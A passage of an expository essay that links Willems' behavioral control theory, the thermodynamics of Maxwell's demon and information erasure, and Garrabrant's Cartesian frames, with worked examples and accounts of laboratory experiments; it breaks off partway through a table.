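Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, made the case with a device that closes a door automatically. It has a spring to pull the door shut and a damper to stop it from slamming. Let θ be the angle of the door, F the force from the device and P the force from anyone pushing the door. If M is the door's mass, its equation is

M · θ″ = F + P,

where θ″ is the door's acceleration. (Willems neglects friction in the hinges.) The device has its own mass m, a damping coefficient D and a spring constant K, so its equation is

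m · θ″ + D · θ′ + K · θ = −F,

where θ′ is the speed. Adding the two equations eliminates F:

(M + m) · θ″ + D · θ′ + K · θ = P.

The designer wants a light device, a spring that closes the door quickly but lets people open it, and slightly less damping than would prevent overshoot. In suitable units, suppose M = 9, m = 1, D = 18 and K = 10. Damping of 20 would be just enough to prevent overshoot. A steady push of 5 holds the door open at an angle of 5/10 = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

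This is an ordinary control problem, with the door as the plant and the device as the controller. But if we read the device as a feedback processor, it measures θ and responds with the force

F = −θ″ − 18θ′ − 10θ.

A version of the device that used a sensor would have to differentiate the sensor's measurement twice, which control engineers avoid because it amplifies noise. If the measurement had an error of 0.001 radians that oscillated about 16 times a second, the second-derivative term alone would produce false forces of up to 10. The real device has no sensor, so it doesn't produce these false forces.

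The reading also gives the wrong number of state variables. The closed loop has two, an angle and a speed, because the door and the device move together. An engineer following the reading would expect four, because the future of each part depends on its own angle and speed. An ordinary electronic controller can start at any moment, but whoever installs this device first has to make its angle and speed match the door's, usually by attaching it when the door is shut and at rest.

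Willems thought the most important difficulty was the direction of cause and effect. Physically, it is natural to say that forces move both the door and the device. Treating the device as a feedback processor makes force the cause of the door's motion but the effect of the device's motion, although both are mechanical systems of the same kind.

Willems still considered the input-output structure of the usual diagram often indispensable for devices such as amplifiers, and for logic devices in general. Imposing either the voltage or the current on a resistor determines the other, but imposing a voltage on the output of an amplifier does not produce the corresponding voltage at its input. He also kept the words "plant" and "controller", but said that only an "evolutionary" point of view justifies the distinction, because we can tell which is which only after we understand how the combined system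 came to exist and what it is for.

### What interconnection can achieve

The two main theorems in Willems' 1997 paper concern systems described by linear differential equations with constant coefficients. The first is about a system's characteristic polynomial, whose roots determine how fast its motions grow or die out. For example, the door and its closer have the polynomial s² + 1.8s + 1 when nobody is pushing the door. A system is autonomous if its past determines its future. Willems proved that if a plant is not autonomous, then for any characteristic polynomial we choose, some controller will give the combined system that polynomial.

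Willems wrote that this result "goes against the grain" and "invites protest", because it does not require that the controller be able to influence the unstable part of the plant. Suppose a plant has a variable x that grows according to x′ = x regardless of a second variable u, which is free. A "controller" with the laws x = 0 and u = 0 makes the combined system stable, because the only path that satisfies the laws of both plant and controller is the one where x and u stay at zero. But if x is already 1, no device could stabilize the plant.

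Willems therefore defined a *regular* interconnection as one in which the combined system has as many independent equations as its two parts have in total. The plant above has one equation and the controller has two, but together they have only two independent equations, because x = 0 already implies x′ = x, so the interconnection is not regular. A plant can be stabilized by a regular interconnection exactly when each of its paths could continue in a way that tends to zero.

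The second theorem requires a controllable plant, meaning one that can switch from any of its paths to any other after some delay. The designer can then choose any smaller set of the plant's paths that is a behavior of the same linear kind, and some controller will keep exactly those paths through a regular interconnection.

Every regular interconnection can also be drawn as a feedback loop, but the feedback may be singular, as it is for the door closer. In regular feedback, the number of state variables in the connected system is also the sum of the numbers in the two separate systems, and the two can be connected at any moment, while singular feedback may require preparing them first. In *Compatibility of Behavior Interconnections*, Julius and van der Schaft extend this distinction to systems that need not be linear, using a weaker condition that allows time to steer each system onto a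 suitable path before they are connected. They prove that, for linear systems, a controller can achieve exactly the same behaviors under this condition as under regular interconnection.

Regularity also excludes some things that people can do. Willems considered a weight on top of a rod, which somebody balances like a stick on a hand. Nailing both the weight and the base of the rod in place would stabilize it. Willems called this "a harsh measure". It is not regular, because the nails make some of the rod's own equations redundant. He left open whether such interconnections should count as control.

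### Controllers that reach only some variables

Most controllers share only some of the plant's variables. Let w be the variables that somebody wants to control and c the ones that the controller shares. Willems defines two behaviors for w. The hidden behavior N contains the paths of w that are possible when c is zero throughout. The realizable behavior P contains those that are possible with some path of c. For linear systems, a controller can achieve a behavior 𝒦 exactly when

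N ⊆ 𝒦 ⊆ P.

Suppose a fan can blow on the door but cannot sense its angle. The controller then shares only the force F, while w consists of the angle and any push. The hidden behavior is everything the door can do with the fan off, including drifting open at a constant speed with nobody pushing. Any behavior the fan can achieve must include that drift, so the fan cannot replace the door closer. The closer can stop the drift because it shares the angle as well.

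Praagman and Trentelman (2005), in *Parametrization of All Regularly Implementing Controllers*, give the extra condition for regular interconnections, which is that every path in P must be the sum of a path in 𝒦 and a path in the controllable part of P. For controllers that share all of the plant's variables, they also give one formula for all controllers that regularly achieve a chosen behavior. The formula lets a designer add multiples of the plant's equations to the controller's equations.

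With nobody pushing, the door's equation is 9θ″ − F = 0. Subtracting a ninth of this from the closer's equation gives

F = −16.2θ′ − 9θ.

A motor with sensors for angle and speed could follow this rule. It would need a power supply, but it would not have to differentiate anything twice, and it could start at any moment. The door would close exactly as it does with the spring and damper, though it would respond about 11 per cent more to a push. The desired behavior therefore does not determine the physical design of the controller.

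When a system has outside disturbances, the choice of controller needs a further restriction. Otherwise, a controller with the law P = 0, where P is again the push on the door, would solve the designer's problem by excluding every path where someone pushes. Willems required in 1998 that an admissible controller leave disturbances free. With this restriction, a designer can still choose any characteristic polynomial if the variables to be controlled are controllable when there are no disturbances, and if they can be deduced from the variables the controller shares with the system.

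### Quantum networks

In *Quantum Behaviors and Networks*, James and Gough extend the approach to quantum physics. They describe how a quantum system's variables, which are mathematical operators, change over time. The system's behavior cannot be made of paths of numbers, because some pairs of variables, such as position and momentum, do not have definite values at the same time.

They describe each component by its internal energy and its connections to light beams and other systems. In their example, light from one optical cavity (a pair of mirrors with light between them) enters a second cavity, and the two cavities also exchange energy directly through a material between them. The energy of this exchange is a sum of products of the two cavities' variables, and it is the same whichever cavity we list first. But the beam has a direction, so that part of the network still has an input-output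 structure.

An engineer could treat the first cavity as the plant and the second as its controller. The controller would then be another quantum system, and it would influence the plant without anyone measuring the plant and computing a response. James and Gough note that such a network is itself an open quantum system, so it can be a component of a larger network.

### Reception and the fundamental lemma

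Willems reported in 1997 that his approach had been widely accepted for modelling but much less so for control. He thought engineers found it natural to see controls as inputs and measurements as outputs. They also knew that the variables of any linear system with constant coefficients can be divided into inputs and outputs, so they thought they lost nothing by starting with that division.

Karl Åström, co-author of the textbook that defines feedback as mutual influence, was more sympathetic. Willems (2008), in *Interconnected Systems*, quotes him as saying in 2006 that block diagrams were "unsuitable for serious physical modeling" and describing a "control/physics barrier". Åström called modelling based on behaviors a good alternative. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *On the Abstract Structure of the Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory*, showed that joining systems by shared variables has the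 same mathematical form as gluing shapes together along a common part.

The approach has had more influence on control through a result that Willems published in 2005 with Paolo Rapisarda, Ivan Markovsky and Bart De Moor, now known as the fundamental lemma. It shows how a single recording of a linear system can replace its equations. Suppose the tenant's room starts at the outside temperature, which stays constant, and she runs the heating for one hour out of five:

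| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Degrees above outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

She now wants to predict how warm the room will be after an hour that starts 5 degrees above the outside temperature with the heating set to 2. In one recorded hour, the room started at the outside temperature with the heating at 1 and ended 1 degree above outside. In another, it started 1 degree above outside with the heating off and ended 0.9 degrees above. Adding twice the first hour to five times the second gives 2 · 1 + 5 · 0.9 = 6.5 degrees above outside, which she can calculate without knowing the room's equation.

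In general, suppose the system has n state variables and we want to know all its possible paths of length L. The lemma requires a controllable linear system and an input that is "persistently exciting" of order L + n. This means that any input sequence of length L + n can be produced by scaling and adding recorded stretches of input of that length. Every path of length L is then a combination of recorded stretches of the same length. For the tenant's room, n is 1 and L is 2, so the recording must last at least five hours to meet this condition. Five hours with the heating off would not meet it, because scaling and adding zero inputs gives only zero inputs.

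In 2019, Jeremy Coulson, John Lygeros and Florian Dörfler used the lemma for data-enabled predictive control (DeePC). At each step, the controller searches for a combination of recorded stretches that matches the recent past and has the best future, then applies the first input from that future. According to *Fast-DeePC* (2026), DeePC is equivalent to predictive control with an exact model if the measurements contain no noise and the recording is varied enough.

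Real measurements contain noise, so engineers add terms to the optimization that penalize unreliable combinations. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists stability and respect for constraints among the guarantees available for such controllers, but these require suitable tuning and a long enough planning horizon. Researchers have recently used the method to damp oscillations in power grids (*Data-Driven Predictive Control for Wide-Area Power Oscillation Damping*, 2026) and to control gene expression in living cells (*Host-Aware Control of Gene Expression using Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, 2026). *Data-Driven Control in Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2026) extends the lemma to systems that no finite list of state variables can describe.

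Computing time can be a problem. In a robot experiment in *From Shadow to Light* (2025), DeePC followed the intended path accurately, but each calculation took 0.2 seconds and the hardware required a new command every 0.1 seconds, so the robot's motion became slow and jerky. A variant called DeeNE took 0.03 seconds per calculation, with similar accuracy, and the robot moved smoothly.

These applications support Willems' idea that a system is the set of its possible paths, but they are weaker evidence for his view of control. DeePC divides the recorded variables into inputs and outputs, and a computer calculates one from the other. Willems himself thought the usual diagram suited this kind of controller.

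### Who chooses the controller

In Willems' theory, the controller is a physical system with its own laws rather than a rule that acts on the plant from outside, but a designer still has to choose it. Willems divided control theory into three problems: describing the admissible controllers, describing the properties the combined system should have, and finding an admissible controller that produces those properties. The theorems help with the third problem, but the designer supplies the answers to the first two.

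The device's purpose does not appear in the equations either. The equation for the door with its closer, 10θ″ + 18θ′ + 10θ = P, would also describe a slightly heavier door with stiff, springy hinges and no closer. Someone who had only this equation could not tell that part of the system was there to control the rest. Willems therefore had to appeal to the system's history to distinguish plant from controller.

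We could try to include the designer by treating the spring constant K as a variable and adding her as a third system that restricts it. The intersection would then contain only the paths that the door, the device and the designer all allow. But we would have to specify her behavior ourselves, and it would include the springs she might choose but not her reasons for choosing one.

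## Maxwell's demon and the physical cost of measurement and memory

Willems' door closer has no sensor or memory, but a thermostat has both. The usual equations for the room ignore the physical effects of measuring and remembering. Physicists have studied these effects since 1867, when James Clerk Maxwell described a thought experiment in a letter to a friend.

Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a door between two chambers of gas at the same temperature. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow molecules through in the other, so one chamber warms and the other cools, although nobody has done any work on the gas. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of a closed system never falls. Lord Kelvin later called the being a demon.

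In control terms, the gas is the plant and the demon is a feedback controller (Sagawa and Ueda, 2011, *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Feedback Control*). Maxwell accounted for the energy and entropy of the gas but not of the demon. The physicist Marian Smoluchowski showed why this omission matters for the simplest mechanical demon, a trapdoor so light that a fast molecule can push it open. Such a door would also shake with heat, so it would open at random and let molecules through in both directions.

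### Szilard's engine

In 1929, Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a box whose walls are at temperature T. de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025), in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, describe the cycle as follows:

1. The demon looks to see which half of the box the molecule is in.
2. It slides a thin wall into the middle and attaches a weight, so that the molecule will lift the weight by pushing the wall.
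3. The molecule slowly pushes the wall to the far end. The work would cool it, but heat from the box's surroundings keeps it at temperature T.
4. The demon takes out the wall, and the molecule again has the whole box.

The pressure of a one-molecule gas is kT/V, where V is its volume and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. As the gas expands from V/2 to V, it does work equal to the integral of kT/V, which is kT ln 2. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A kilowatt-hour is about 10²⁷ times as much. But the demon could repeat the cycle forever, turning heat from a single source into work with no other apparent effect, which the second law forbids.

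In a quantum calculation, inserting the wall takes some work, but the expansion returns it, and the net work extracted with one particle is still kT ln 2.

### Entropy and mutual information

A demon that guessed where the molecule was would gain nothing on average, so the work depends on what it learns. The Shannon entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

S(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

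The Shannon entropy for a molecule equally likely to be in either half is ln 2 nats (about 0.693), or one bit. For a system in thermal equilibrium, multiplying the Shannon entropy of its microscopic state, in nats, by Boltzmann's constant k gives its thermodynamic entropy.

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y:

I(X:Y) = S(X) − S(X|Y),

where S(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. It also equals S(X) + S(Y) − S(X,Y), where S(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair, so X tells us as much about Y as Y tells us about X.

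Suppose the demon's eyesight is poor, and it reports the wrong half one time in ten. The remaining entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, so it learns 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. It should no longer let the wall travel the whole way, because one time in ten the wall would have to squeeze the molecule into no space at all. The best it can do is stop when the side where it thinks the molecule is fills 90 per cent of the box, and then remove the wall. If it was right, it gains kT ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588kT. If it was wrong, it loses kT ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.609kT. The average is

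0.9 · 0.588kT − 0.1 · 1.609kT = 0.368kT,

which is exactly kT times the mutual information.

This is an instance of a general limit. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can become work at a constant temperature, and without feedback, the work somebody extracts cannot exceed the free energy the system loses. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, give the bound with feedback:

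extracted work ≤ loss of free energy + kT · I.

Szilard's engine returns to its initial state, so it loses no free energy, and all its work comes from the second term.

### From measurement to erasure

Szilard assumed that measuring the molecule creates at least enough entropy to preserve the second law. He suspected that memory was involved, but could not say whether the entropy came from measuring, recording or forgetting.

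Léon Brillouin attributed the demon's energy dissipation to measurement in 1951, and Dennis Gabor independently reached a similar conclusion. A box at a uniform temperature is full of thermal radiation, so the demon cannot pick out the molecule by the existing light. It needs a lamp hot enough for its photons to stand out, and using the lamp dissipates energy of the order of kT or more. This shows only that one way of measuring dissipates energy. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues also call the argument a vicious circle, because it relies on properties of thermal radiation that physicists derive using the second law.

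In 1961, Rolf Landauer studied memory instead. He considered a bit stored as a particle in one of two wells, the left for 0 and the right for 1. If we know the bit is 1, we can push the particle over the barrier and recover the energy as we slow it down on the other side. Erasing the bit means using one procedure that leaves the particle on the left wherever it started. No frictionless procedure can do this, because the same procedure run backwards would have to take a particle from a single starting point to two different places, and the laws of mechanics allow only one.

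The least wasteful procedure is easier to see if we replace the wells with two boxes of equal size. We remove the wall between them and slowly compress the particle into the left box. This takes kT ln 2 of work, which ends up as heat in the surroundings. Landauer's principle is that erasing a bit takes at least this much work. The principle applies to operations whose inputs we cannot work out from their outputs, such as erasure, but not to swapping 0 and 1.

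In 1982, Charles Bennett used this to put the demon's cost at the end of the cycle. He described a demon that measures the molecule without any minimum expenditure of work. Its memory is blank at the start and contains "left" or "right" at the end, so before it can begin again it has to erase one bit, which costs the kT ln 2 that it gained. (Oliver Penrose had made the same point about a decade earlier.)

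Bennett also showed that a computer can avoid erasing its intermediate results. It records every step on a spare tape, copies the answer, and then runs the computation backwards until the spare tape is blank. This does not help the demon, because it can undo its record only while the molecule is still in the half where the demon saw it, and by the end of the cycle the molecule could be anywhere. Bennett's account became the standard one, and *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) still gives it as the resolution.

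### Moving the cost

Landauer's two boxes had equal volumes. Sagawa and Ueda let them differ and found that erasure then has no fixed minimum cost. Let the box for 0 take up a share t of the memory's volume. If the two results are equally likely and the demon makes no mistakes, the lowest average costs, in units of kT, are:

| t | Measurement | Erasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
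| 4/5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 9/10 | 1.10 | −0.41 | 0.69 |

When t is 4/5, we begin the erasure by sliding the wall slowly to the centre. This takes 0.47kT of work if the particle is in the large box and yields 0.92kT if it is in the small one, for an average gain of 0.22kT. We then remove the wall and compress the particle into the original large box, which takes 0.22kT, so the erasure requires no net work on average. But recording a 1, which happens half the time, takes kT ln 4, or 1.39kT, because the particle must be moved from the large box to the small one during the measurement. When t is 9/10, the erasure produces work, but the measurement takes correspondingly more.

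For the general case, let H be the entropy of the recorded results and ΔF the average amount by which measurement raises the memory's free energy. Sagawa and Ueda prove that

measurement work ≥ ΔF − kT(H − I)

erasure work ≥ kTH − ΔF.

The two lines add up to kT · I, whatever the design of the memory. Feedback can add at most kT · I to the extracted work, so the demon cannot produce a net gain in work. In *The demon is in the details*, Millev (2009) tentatively described the advance by saying that the demon "has now been integrated into the system".

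The physicist Kurt Jacobs thinks that the usual claim that measurement can be done without expending energy overlooks the energy the measuring device loses. His paper *Quantum measurement and the first law of thermodynamics* starts with a memory in equilibrium at the same temperature as the gas, and shows that a demon using it cannot extract any net work. The memory must first be put into a more ordered state, which takes at least as much work as the demon will later gain. A colder reservoir reduces the work needed, but only one at absolute zero would eliminate it. We can call this work the preparation for the next measurement or the erasure of the last one. Jacobs accepts that this choice is partly a matter of interpretation, but he does not accept that the device's loss of energy is also a matter of interpretation.

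### The balance at each step

Sagawa (2017), in *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information*, shows that the second law holds at every step of the cycle, though Bennett's explanation may suggest that the demon breaks it while the molecule expands and makes up for it later. The next table follows one cycle with a symmetric memory, counting only the molecule's position (left or right) and the recorded result. The numbers are in bits, and the last column gives the change in the surroundings since the start.

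| | Molecule | Memory | Mutual information | Molecule and memory together | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before measurement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After measurement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After expansion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| After erasure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth number in each row is the sum of the first two minus the third, because uncertainty that the molecule and the memory share counts only once. The last two columns always add up to 1, so the total entropy never falls. During the expansion, the surroundings lose one bit of entropy as heat flows into the box. At the same time, the memory stops matching the molecule's position, which raises their joint entropy by one bit. A calculation that left out the mutual information would miss this increase and count only the surroundings' loss.

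Sagawa concludes that we do not need erasure to reconcile the demon with the second law. We still need erasure to explain why the demon cannot run forever. After one expansion, the demon has lifted a weight but used up a blank memory, so the blank memory works like fuel.

### What a sensor can add to control

Control theory has a related limit that does not involve heat. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down and a controller wants it up. The controller can only flip the switch or leave it alone. Without a sensor (open-loop control), neither action makes the switch's position more certain. With a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time, the controller can flip the switch whenever the reading is "down", and the switch ends up in the right position 90 per cent of the time. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469, a reduction of 0.531 bits, which equals the mutual information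 between the reading and the switch's original position.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove that no controller can do better than this. If ΔH is the reduction in the plant's entropy, then

ΔH with feedback ≤ greatest ΔH without feedback + I.

Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that the first term on the right is the largest reduction in entropy that open-loop control could achieve from *any* initial distribution. This term can be large. For example, if the controller could push the switch up from either position, it would remove the whole bit without a sensor. But this would be an erasure in Landauer's sense, so the entropy of the controller and the surroundings would have to rise by at least as much.

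The theorem covers a single action, whereas the data-rate theorem concerns the bits that an unstable plant needs at every step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several actions very weak, because it guarantees only that *some* strategies obey the bound. According to *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), physicists have obtained similar results for thermodynamic entropy under repeated feedback. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) builds on the theorem to develop a theory of control based on mutual information, and applies it to reducing the drag of a turbulent flow along a wall.

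### Demons in the laboratory

In 2010, Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues gave what Sagawa calls the first quantitative demonstration of a demon extracting work. They used a microscopic particle in a potential shaped like a spiral staircase, with steps comparable in height to kT. Heat made the particle jump up and down at random. The experimenters measured its position at regular intervals, and whenever it had jumped up, they changed the potential to block its way back down. The particle climbed the staircase and gained more free energy than the work they had done on it. The excess was about 28 per cent of the maximum the information allowed.

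In 2014, Jonne Koski and colleagues built a Szilard engine that used a single electron. The electron could move between two small metal islands and was at first equally likely to be on either. A detector located it, and the experimenters quickly changed a voltage to trap it there. They then slowly returned the voltage to its initial value, and the electron absorbed heat from its surroundings as it became free to move again. The engine extracted kT ln 2 of work per bit with a fidelity of 75 per cent. In a second experiment that year, Koski and colleagues tested a version with measurement errors.

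Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's principle in 2012 with a glass bead about 2 micrometres wide. A laser that switched rapidly between two points created two wells, and the well the bead occupied represented one bit. To erase the bit, they took one second to lower the barrier between the wells from more than 8kT to 2.2kT, tilted the wells with a steadily growing force, and took another second to restore the barrier. They used the bead's path to calculate the heat released and averaged it over more than 600 cycles.

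Some erasures failed, which lowers the bound. If a fraction r of erasures succeed, the minimum average heat is kT[ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]. For r = 0.9 this is again 0.368kT, because the calculation is the same as for a measurement that is right nine times in ten. Bérut and colleagues found that the average heat fell towards the bound as they slowed the erasure, and that the excess was roughly inversely proportional to the erasure's duration. Sagawa reports that in 2016 Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer demonstrated erasure with an asymmetric memory.

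In the staircase and single-electron experiments, the demon was ordinary laboratory equipment, and nobody counted the electricity it used. In 2017, Nathanaël Cottet and colleagues included the demon's memory in the system they studied. Their engine was a superconducting circuit with two energy levels, and the memory was a microwave cavity next to it. A first pulse filled the cavity with photons only if the circuit was in its lower level. A second pulse could then collect energy from a circuit in the upper level, but photons in the cavity prevented a circuit in the lower level from absorbing energy from the pulse. The experimenters could therefore track the entropy of the memory as well as the energy of the engine.

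### Demons without an outside controller

In 2015, Koski and colleagues built a complete Maxwell's demon on a chip. Electrons passed one at a time through a small island (the system), which sat near a second island (the demon). When an electron entered the system, its charge pushed an electron out of the demon. This left the demon more positive, so the first electron needed more energy to leave, and it took that energy from heat. Once it had left, an electron returned to the demon, which made it harder for the next electron to enter the system. The system therefore cooled as current flowed through it, while the demon warmed up. No computer took readings or chose voltages during the run.

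In an autonomous demon like this, measurement and feedback happen continuously, so we cannot add up the entropy changes of separate stages. Jordan Horowitz and Massimiliano Esposito showed in 2014 how to use rates instead. Each jump of the demon's electron or the system's electron can change the mutual information between demon and system. In steady operation the mutual information stays constant, so the demon's jumps must create it as fast as the system's jumps use it up. If this rate is R nats per second, the entropy of the system's surroundings can fall by at most kR per second, and the entropy of the demon's surroundings must rise by at least kR per second.

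Another kind of autonomous demon has a supply of blank memory. In Dibyendu Mandal and Christopher Jarzynski's 2012 model, a tape of zeros moves past a device that absorbs heat and lifts a weight. The tape leaves with a random mixture of zeros and ones. Sagawa reports a 2017 proof that the two approaches are equivalent in general.

Such a demon has no controller outside the model, and the equations treat the two islands alike. The physicist, who is interested in cooling one of them, assigns the names "system" and "demon". Someone also has to supply the voltage that drives the current.

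Maxwell's demons may exist naturally in living cells, where molecular machines respond to random motion. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) suggests that cells may save energy this way and calls for direct experiments on molecular machines to test this. Other researchers are asking how large a demon can be. *Will a Large Complex System be a Maxwell Demon?* (2026) cites a 2022 proposal for a demon that could work at macroscopic scales, as well as recent work on the pumps that move ions into and out of cells.

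### The charge of circularity

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton argued in two papers of 1998 and 1999 that appeals to information had not helped to show why the demon must fail. They posed a dilemma. If we assume that the demon obeys the second law, we already know that it must fail, and using that law to derive an entropy increase from measurement or erasure adds nothing to the proof. If we do not assume this, we need a new principle about information, and they saw no good independent reason to accept one.

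Bennett replied in 2003 that Landauer's principle is, in a sense, a consequence of the second law, but that it still explains where a demon's attempt to violate that law fails. This is a fair defence of the principle as an explanation, but it also concedes that the principle cannot be evidence for the second law.

A stronger reply derives the principle from mechanics. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues present a version of a proof by David Reeb and Michael Wolf. The proof assumes that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and uncorrelated with the memory, and that the two then evolve together under the reversible laws of quantum mechanics. Their separate entropies initially add up to their joint entropy. Reversible evolution leaves the joint entropy unchanged, and any correlation that develops makes the sum of the separate entropies larger, so that sum cannot fall. If the memory loses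 ln 2 of entropy, the surroundings must therefore gain at least ln 2. The equilibrium state has the most entropy for its energy, so the surroundings can gain this entropy only by absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat.

These assumptions do not include the second law. Funo, Ueda and Sagawa (2018), in *Quantum Fluctuation Theorems*, derive the second law in much the same way and regard it as a general form of Landauer's principle. Earman and Norton were therefore right that the principle does not independently support the law, but both can now be derived from other assumptions. The weak point is the assumption of thermal equilibrium. Funo and colleagues call it crucial, but Sagawa acknowledges that physicists do not yet fully understand how equilibrium arises from quantum mechanics.

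### Who moves the wall

Norton's second objection concerns the ideal procedures behind these bounds. Someone has to slide the walls and tilt the wells, and the calculations assume that this creates no entropy if done slowly enough. But a molecular-scale device that moves slowly, with almost no net force on it, will drift backwards as often as forwards. Norton calculated that for a process to be 20 times as likely to be at its end as at its beginning, it must create entropy of k ln 20, or about 3k. This is more than four times the k ln 2 in the bounds, and a cycle has several such steps. *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) cites a recent preprint of his on erasure, "Too Good to Be True".

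The experiments do not settle this, because they count the heat from the bead but not from the laser and motor that carried out the erasure. Norton's argument does not contradict Landauer's bound, which is only a minimum, but it suggests that most of the heat from a very small controller would be in excess of that minimum.

Recent theory has also found that the resources needed for erasure depend on how it is carried out. The simplest method swaps the memory's state with that of a second bit in thermal equilibrium, which is almost always 0 because its 1 state has a higher energy. If the gap between the two energies is 5kT, the swap fails to produce a 0 about once in 150 times and takes 2.5kT of work on average. A gap of 10kT reduces the failures to about 1 in 22,000 but doubles the work to 5kT, so perfect erasure by this method would take infinite energy.

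A very slow procedure can approach perfect erasure using kT ln 2 of energy, but it needs unlimited time. More recently, de Oliveira Junior and colleagues report that both the energy and the time can be finite. The complexity of the operations that control how the memory interacts with the machines that erase it must then grow without limit.

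## Formalisms in which the boundary can be moved

The physicists who built a demon on a chip had to decide which island to call the demon, because their equations did not specify it. Willems likewise needed a system's history, in addition to its equations, to tell the plant from the controller. Two recent formalisms include the choice of boundary in the mathematics. Cartesian frames describe what a chooser could do, for any way of dividing a situation into a chooser and the rest. Open games are pieces of games that a modeller can join together.

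### Options, environments and worlds

Scott Garrabrant, one of the two authors of *Embedded Agency*, developed Cartesian frames in 2020. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds. It consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world a · e to each pair. We can write it as a table:

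| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Carry none | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry one if and only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry one if and only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Someone who has to decide before she knows the weather can choose only from the top two rows. The table looks like Savage's, but its cells contain whole worlds instead of consequences for her.

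A fact corresponds to the set S of worlds where it is true. Garrabrant defines four things that an agent may be able to do with it:

- She can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- She can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- She controls S if she can both ensure it and prevent it.
- She observes S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, she also has an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the resulting world is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it is not.

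With the top two rows, the person controls whether she has an umbrella. She observes only facts that are true in every world or in none. With all four rows, she also controls whether her umbrella matches the weather, and she observes the rain. Here, observing a fact means being able to make a choice depend on it.

### Why nobody observes what they control

Garrabrant proves that no agent can both observe and control the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one option. If a person who controls whether she carries an umbrella could also observe it, she would need the option "carry one if and only if I carry none", which is impossible.

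In general, suppose she controls S. Then in any column, some option a₁ gives a world in S and some option a₀ gives a world outside S. If she also observes S, she has an option a that copies a₀ inside S and a₁ outside it. If a gives a world in S in this column, it must be the world a₀ gives, which is outside S. If a gives a world outside S, it must be the world a₁ gives, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory, so she has no such option and cannot both control and observe S. The same kind of diagonal argument shows that no machine can solve the halting problem.

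If the table has rows but no columns, the decision maker trivially controls and observes everything. If it has both, she can ensure and observe any fact that is true in every world in the table, but she can't prevent it.

In Garrabrant's next example, a person can "observe" an event without seeing it. He adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the person is born, so all four rows contain the same world there. She no longer controls anything, because the meteor world is in every row and cannot be both inside and outside a set. But she still counts as observing the meteor, since her options never differ in that column. For the same reason, someone with only one option observes everything.

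A thermostat is consistent with the theorem, even though it measures the temperature that it controls, because it measures the temperature at one time and controls it at a later one. Suppose the tenant turns her heating on or off at eight, which determines whether the room is warm or cold at nine, when she opens or closes the window. Over the whole evening, she has four options and the environment has one. She controls both the temperature at nine and the window, and observes neither.

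*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines an operation called externalizing, which moves a choice from the agent to the environment. If we externalize the choice at eight, the table has two columns, warm and cold, and four rows, including "open the window if and only if the room is warm". This table has the same form as the umbrella table, so the tenant now observes the temperature and controls only the window.

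If she instead *commits* to having the heating on, we delete the two rows where it is off and keep the single column. In either case, Garrabrant and colleagues call the tenant with less to decide a subagent of the earlier one. They also treat a member of a team as a subagent of the team, by externalizing what the other members do. For example, a personal assistant might be a subagent of a sales department and of the company, but not of its finance department. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent can be obtained by a commitment followed by externalizing.

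### Coarser and finer tables

A map between two frames shows how one agent could stand in for another. It consists of a function g from the first agent's options to the second's, and a function h from the second environment's options to the first's. They must satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every option a of the first agent and every option f of the second environment, where ⋆ is the second frame's function. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a motorist who knows two roads and then discovers a third. The numbers measure how much she likes each outcome:

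| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road (new) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A map from the two-road table to the three-road table can match each road and each kind of weather with itself. No map goes the other way, because the country road would have to correspond to an option that yields 6, and the two-road table contains no 6. A map therefore exists only if the second agent is at least as strong as the first.

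To change the level of description, we apply a function to the worlds themselves. In another example, someone can ask for chocolate or not, and what she gets depends on what is available:

| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
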